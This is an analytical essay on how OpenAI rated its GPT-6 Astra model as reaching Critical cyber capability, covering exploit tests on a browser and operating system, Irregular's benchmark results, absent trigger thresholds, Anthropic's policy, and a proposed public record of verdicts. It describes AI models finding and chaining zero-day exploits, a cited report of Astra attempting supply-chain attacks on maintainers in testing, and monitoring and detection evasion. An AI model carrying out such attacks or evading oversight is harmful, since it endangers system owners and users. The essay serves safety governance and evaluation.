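A burden of proof does little to constrain a developer that also decides whether it has met that burden. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard "doesn't really say anything", because it would be the right standard for any dangerous ability at any level. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a cyberattack that caused $50 billion in damage and hurt nobody would not qualify.

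### What a wrong verdict costs

A developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model may release it with safeguards that are too weak. One that wrongly restricts a harmless model wastes money and withholds a useful tool. Suppose the first mistake costs M, the second costs F, and p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

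p > F ÷ (F + M)

In an invented example, a missed danger costs $10 billion and a false alarm costs $200 million. The developer should then restrict the model once the probability that it has reached the threshold exceeds about 2%. If a false alarm would also leave defenders without a tool worth $2.3 billion to them, the cost of a false alarm rises to $2.5 billion and the cut-off rises to 20%. If a developer published its cut-off, readers would know what probability it meant by "cannot be ruled out".

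Defenders can lose a great deal from safeguards because their work overlaps with attackers'. For example, they write working exploits to find out which flaws in their own systems need urgent repair. OpenAI measured how often its models complete such tasks with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, its access level for vetted defenders.

| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
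|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders without special access could do little of this work with either model. Sol was rated only High, so most of the restriction on these tasks came with that earlier rating, and the Critical rating added little. Vetted defenders can do nearly all the exploit work, so the restrictions most hurt defenders who can't get vetted or have to wait.

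Waiting can also do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief "defender's window" in which they can use advanced AI to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to these models, but later results support it. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the company's specialised hacking model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI also sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings, with proposed patches. A needless delay would have left those flaws open for longer.

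Safeguards also use computing power. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

These drawbacks are a reason to set up vetted access early, because a false alarm does much less harm if defenders can keep working. They don't justify a different verdict on what the model can do.

### The Astra decision

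OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from its first public doubt about Astra to releasing the model.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
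| 28 August | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

OpenAI reached the verdict based on a few days of internal tests and experts' views, and made its August announcement the next morning. It began encrypting Astra's weights, isolating test environments and monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. OpenAI says it then gathered more evidence and concluded that the model met the threshold.

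OpenAI released the model only two days after the designation, but it had acted early on the "cannot rule out" verdict and had been strengthening its safeguards since early August. It published the detailed evidence on the day of the release, so only the evaluators it had invited could examine the model beforehand.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever "broadly deployed". OpenAI gave the public a version that refuses most advanced hacking requests. It gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue users afterwards.

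### The browser and the operating system

The most important evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and builds of a widely used product, and common research tools such as debuggers. The model had to find unknown vulnerabilities and use them to take control of the target. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's programming software, at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task.

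OpenAI allowed its experts to step in only for safety and to check results. They could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research. In ordinary AI-assisted research, a human expert does both, suggesting where to look and stopping the model from wasting time on dead ends.

Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in the browser and produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realized that the build they had supplied lacked some of the public product's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and could run commands on the machine once the browser opened a single file.

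On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities and gain full control from an ordinary user's account. This is privilege escalation, so an attacker would first need some access to the machine. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes a chain of several vulnerabilities, while its system card reports that Astra used one.

Astra's 29 hours can't be compared with a human expert's working time. If 64 subagents ran throughout, the total would be 1,856 agent-hours. Astra may have used far fewer, but OpenAI gives neither the computing cost nor the number of attempts. It is also withholding the products' names because users may not have installed the fixes yet. This is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the targets were.

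### What Irregular found

The security company Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. Irregular groups the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
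| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases. In one widely used database system, it gained the ability to run commands on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them.

Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Its browser attack was also less impressive than the one in OpenAI's test, because Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

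Failing all seven Elite challenges is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. Seven failures in seven tries are compatible with a success rate of up to 41%, using the same 95% interval as for The Last Ones. The difficulty labels are also unreliable, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than the Medium ones.

Irregular and OpenAI ran different tests, which may explain why they seem to disagree about hardened targets. Irregular kept the model off the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access, and neither has published exactly what it means by "hardened". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* rightly warns against conflating Irregular's results with those of other evaluations. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests show that it doesn't break into every target, but they don't invalidate two documented successes.

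### Does the evidence fit the definition?

A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI doesn't specify in its assessment which criterion Astra met, but its plain-language summary describes the first.

| Phrase in the definition | Evidence for Astra | What is missing |
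|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for the browser, the operating system and several of Irregular's targets | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | Flaws ranging from altered text messages to full control of a machine | Severity ratings for each flaw |
| "many" | Two expert-led successes, plus Irregular's varied targets | The number of hardened targets that OpenAI tried |
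| "hardened real-world" | The official browser release and a hardened operating system | Product names and a list of protections, and any success on Irregular's fully hardened targets |
| "critical systems" | Software that critical systems may run on | A published test on industrial, financial or similar systems |
| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no technical help | A browser test with no correction partway through |
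| "end-to-end novel strategies" | 9 of 10 long attack scenarios solved at least once in Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Evidence that the strategies were new and worked against hardened targets |
| "only a high level desired goal" | A single opening prompt with the goal | A test without the source code and prepared builds |

The case for the verdict is that Astra broke both the browser and the operating system, which were realistic, well-defended targets. The experts' correction in the browser test was hardly technical help, because an attacker who tried the exploit on the official release would have found the same problem. Irregular's results show that the ability extends to other kinds of product. Tests also tend to understate what a model can do, since attackers can spend more and improve their tools.

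The best argument against concluding that the threshold has been reached is that two products aren't many. If OpenAI tried only these two and succeeded on both, the success rate on similar targets could still be as low as 16%. If it tried ten and described the two that worked, the evidence is weaker still. The system card mentions "several" such evaluations and describes two. A browser and an operating system are also not critical systems in the usual sense, although a power company or a bank may depend on them. Irregular also found that Astra was no better than Sol at evading detection, which matters for a complete attack on a monitored network.

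On the published evidence, OpenAI was clearly right that it could not rule out Critical ability. The conclusion that the model reached the threshold is probably also right, but it depends on a generous reading of "many" and "critical", or on evidence that OpenAI has not published. Wrongly rating the model Critical would be a safer mistake than wrongly rating it below Critical, though a developer can also benefit from a rating that makes its product look powerful.

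Astra's later success on Zero Energy, AISI's better-defended simulated network, has made the verdict look better. It doesn't prove that Astra can defeat hardened networks, because the router was badly configured, but it is the first published result that bears directly on the second route to Critical.

### No published trigger for Critical hacking ability

OpenAI's framework describes automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level. The biology assessment in the Astra system card gives an indicative threshold for each current test. The table shows the tests for the High level, and the scores count refusals as successes.

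| Biology test | Trigger score | Where it comes from | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | The 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | The experts' most common answers | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | The 80th percentile of 12 experts | 63.5% |

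OpenAI also published preliminary trigger scores for its four biology tests of Critical ability, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra reached none of these scores. Anyone can follow how the company used these numbers to rate Astra High but not Critical, and can dispute the numbers.

The text of the cyber assessment contains no trigger scores for Critical. Either OpenAI had chosen some and kept them private, or it decided without any.

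OpenAI's ratings of other models give a hint of where its threshold might lie. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI rated the first two as Critical and the third as High. If it used a trigger score on this test, that score was probably between 32.1% and 42.4%. But there is no sign that OpenAI used ExploitGym this way, and outsiders shouldn't have to infer the threshold from its ratings.

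Expert-led tests can also be reduced to a number, though this is harder. Before testing, a developer could list the official release versions of five products from different categories, set the budget, and decide that success on three would count as "many". It could give the list to an outside evaluator to hold until users have installed fixes for any flaws found. OpenAI could then have reported that Astra broke, say, two or four of the five products without naming them.

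### Anthropic's decision without a threshold

Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after its scaling policy dropped the cyber category. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic was still testing but had no commitment that would trigger safeguards.

There was plenty of evidence that the model was dangerous, including its complete attacks on AISI's simulated networks. Anthropic gave selected companies early access through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in their software. OpenAI later did something similar with Astra's advanced abilities. A company can evidently be cautious without a formal threshold, and having one would not necessarily have changed the decision on access.

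If Anthropic's scaling policy had used OpenAI's definitions, Mythos Preview would probably have been rated High, and Anthropic would have had to say publicly whether Critical could be ruled out. AISI's results could not have settled this, because its test networks had no active defences. Anthropic's policy never required such a decision, so outsiders have none to check.

The lack of a threshold matters more for later models. If Anthropic gives everyone access to an equally capable successor, it won't break any cyber commitment in its scaling policy. The company may have good reasons, such as better filters or the availability of similar models elsewhere, but it doesn't have to show that they meet a standard it set earlier. OpenAI's definition is vague, but people can at least cite it when they challenge the company's decisions.

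AISI's tests partly make up for this because different companies' models attempt the same attacks. The results can show that one company's model is as capable as a model another company rates High or Critical, even if the first company doesn't use those labels, but they can't require either company to act.

### What outside evaluators add

An outside evaluator can find abilities that the developer missed and failures that the developer might prefer not to emphasise. Irregular found both in Astra, and OpenAI published the unsuccessful attempts alongside the successes. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it did not say whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold.

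The developer controls most of the conditions for outside testing. OpenAI promises in its framework to have outsiders test a model's abilities only if the company considers it warranted, and "when available and feasible". Evaluators may also get too little time. AISI examined how well OpenAI could monitor Astra's reasoning, but could not complete the tests in which the model acts on its own. It warned that the short testing period limited its analysis.

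Evaluators' verdicts would be more useful if they wrote them before seeing the developer's. Suppose an evaluator receives the threshold's definition, the model and the raw records, and concludes "cannot be ruled out" while the developer concludes "reached". Readers would learn that the two disagree about how to interpret the same evidence. If the evaluator publishes only scores, the developer alone decides what the scores mean.

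### Do developers move the line?

Critics suspect that developers rewrite their rules when models get close to the thresholds. This accusation covers several things, some more serious than others.

OpenAI kept its 2025 definition of Critical while it was judging Astra. Its statement of 7 August and the system card both use the 2025 wording. But its summaries replace "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and leave out severity levels, so a reader who sees only a summary will think the threshold is lower than it is.

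OpenAI retired its two tests for High, the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench. Saturation was a good reason to replace them, but the company published no new trigger scores. It also retired a separate hacking test, VulnLMP, in favour of newer automated tests and expert-led work.

A more serious complaint is that OpenAI was too late in revising its rules on what must follow a verdict. The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI designated and released Astra without publishing a new version.

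The framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that it complied, because it paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until new requirements were in place, and delayed parts of Astra's development. But it continued smaller-scale work during August, and it has described its controls without publishing a Critical standard to compare them with.

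Whether continuing smaller-scale work broke OpenAI's commitment depends partly on when the threshold is judged to have been reached. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the continued work is hard to reconcile with it. If the duty began on 1 September, OpenAI can say that the safeguards were ready by then. The framework requires additional safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't clearly require a halt. A developer could exploit this by waiting to declare that a model has reached the threshold until its safeguards are finished. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so, and its early announcement is evidence against it.

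OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. In November, it confirmed that it had since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This delay shows that OpenAI was not only loosening its rules.

Anthropic dropped its cyber category shortly before it announced its most capable hacking model. Although the timing looks bad, Anthropic did not move a threshold, because the category had never contained a definite one. It is fairer to criticise Anthropic for saying the threshold was unclear and then removing the category instead of clarifying it. Anthropic's defence is that rigid commitments made too early can direct effort to the wrong work. This is a reason to revise a commitment, but not to have none for a risk that has become more urgent.

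Google allows itself to raise its alert threshold, which invites the same suspicion. Any developer could address this suspicion by judging the first model after a revision under both the old and new rules. If the old rules would have required more, the developer should say so and explain why it no longer considers the extra requirements necessary.

### A public record of a verdict

A developer could publish the following record in a page or two. The last column shows how much of it OpenAI had published about Astra's hacking ability by the day of release.

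| Entry | What to record | Published for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Exact wording, its date, and which part the verdict relies on | Wording; the part is only implied |
| Verdict | One of the three, with an estimated probability | Verdict without a probability |
| Evidence | A success, a failure or "not tested" for each phrase of the definition | Results, but not matched to phrases |
| Trigger scores | Each score and the date the developer set it | None in the text |
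| Targets | How many the model tried, and how each was protected | Two described; no total |
| Conditions | Model version, software, budget and number of attempts | Software and hours; no budget or number of attempts |
| Human help | Everything people did during the run | Rules and one correction; no full log |
| Contrary evidence | The results that fit the verdict least well | Irregular's failures |
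| Outside view | An evaluator's own verdict, written independently | Results without a verdict |
| Decision | Who recommended it, who approved it and whether anyone disagreed | Roles only |
| Consequences | Safeguards, access rules and the cost to defenders | Yes, in detail |
| Changes | Tests or rules revised since the last model, and the verdict under the old ones | Retired tests; no comparison |
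| Review | The date of the next review, and what would change the verdict | None |
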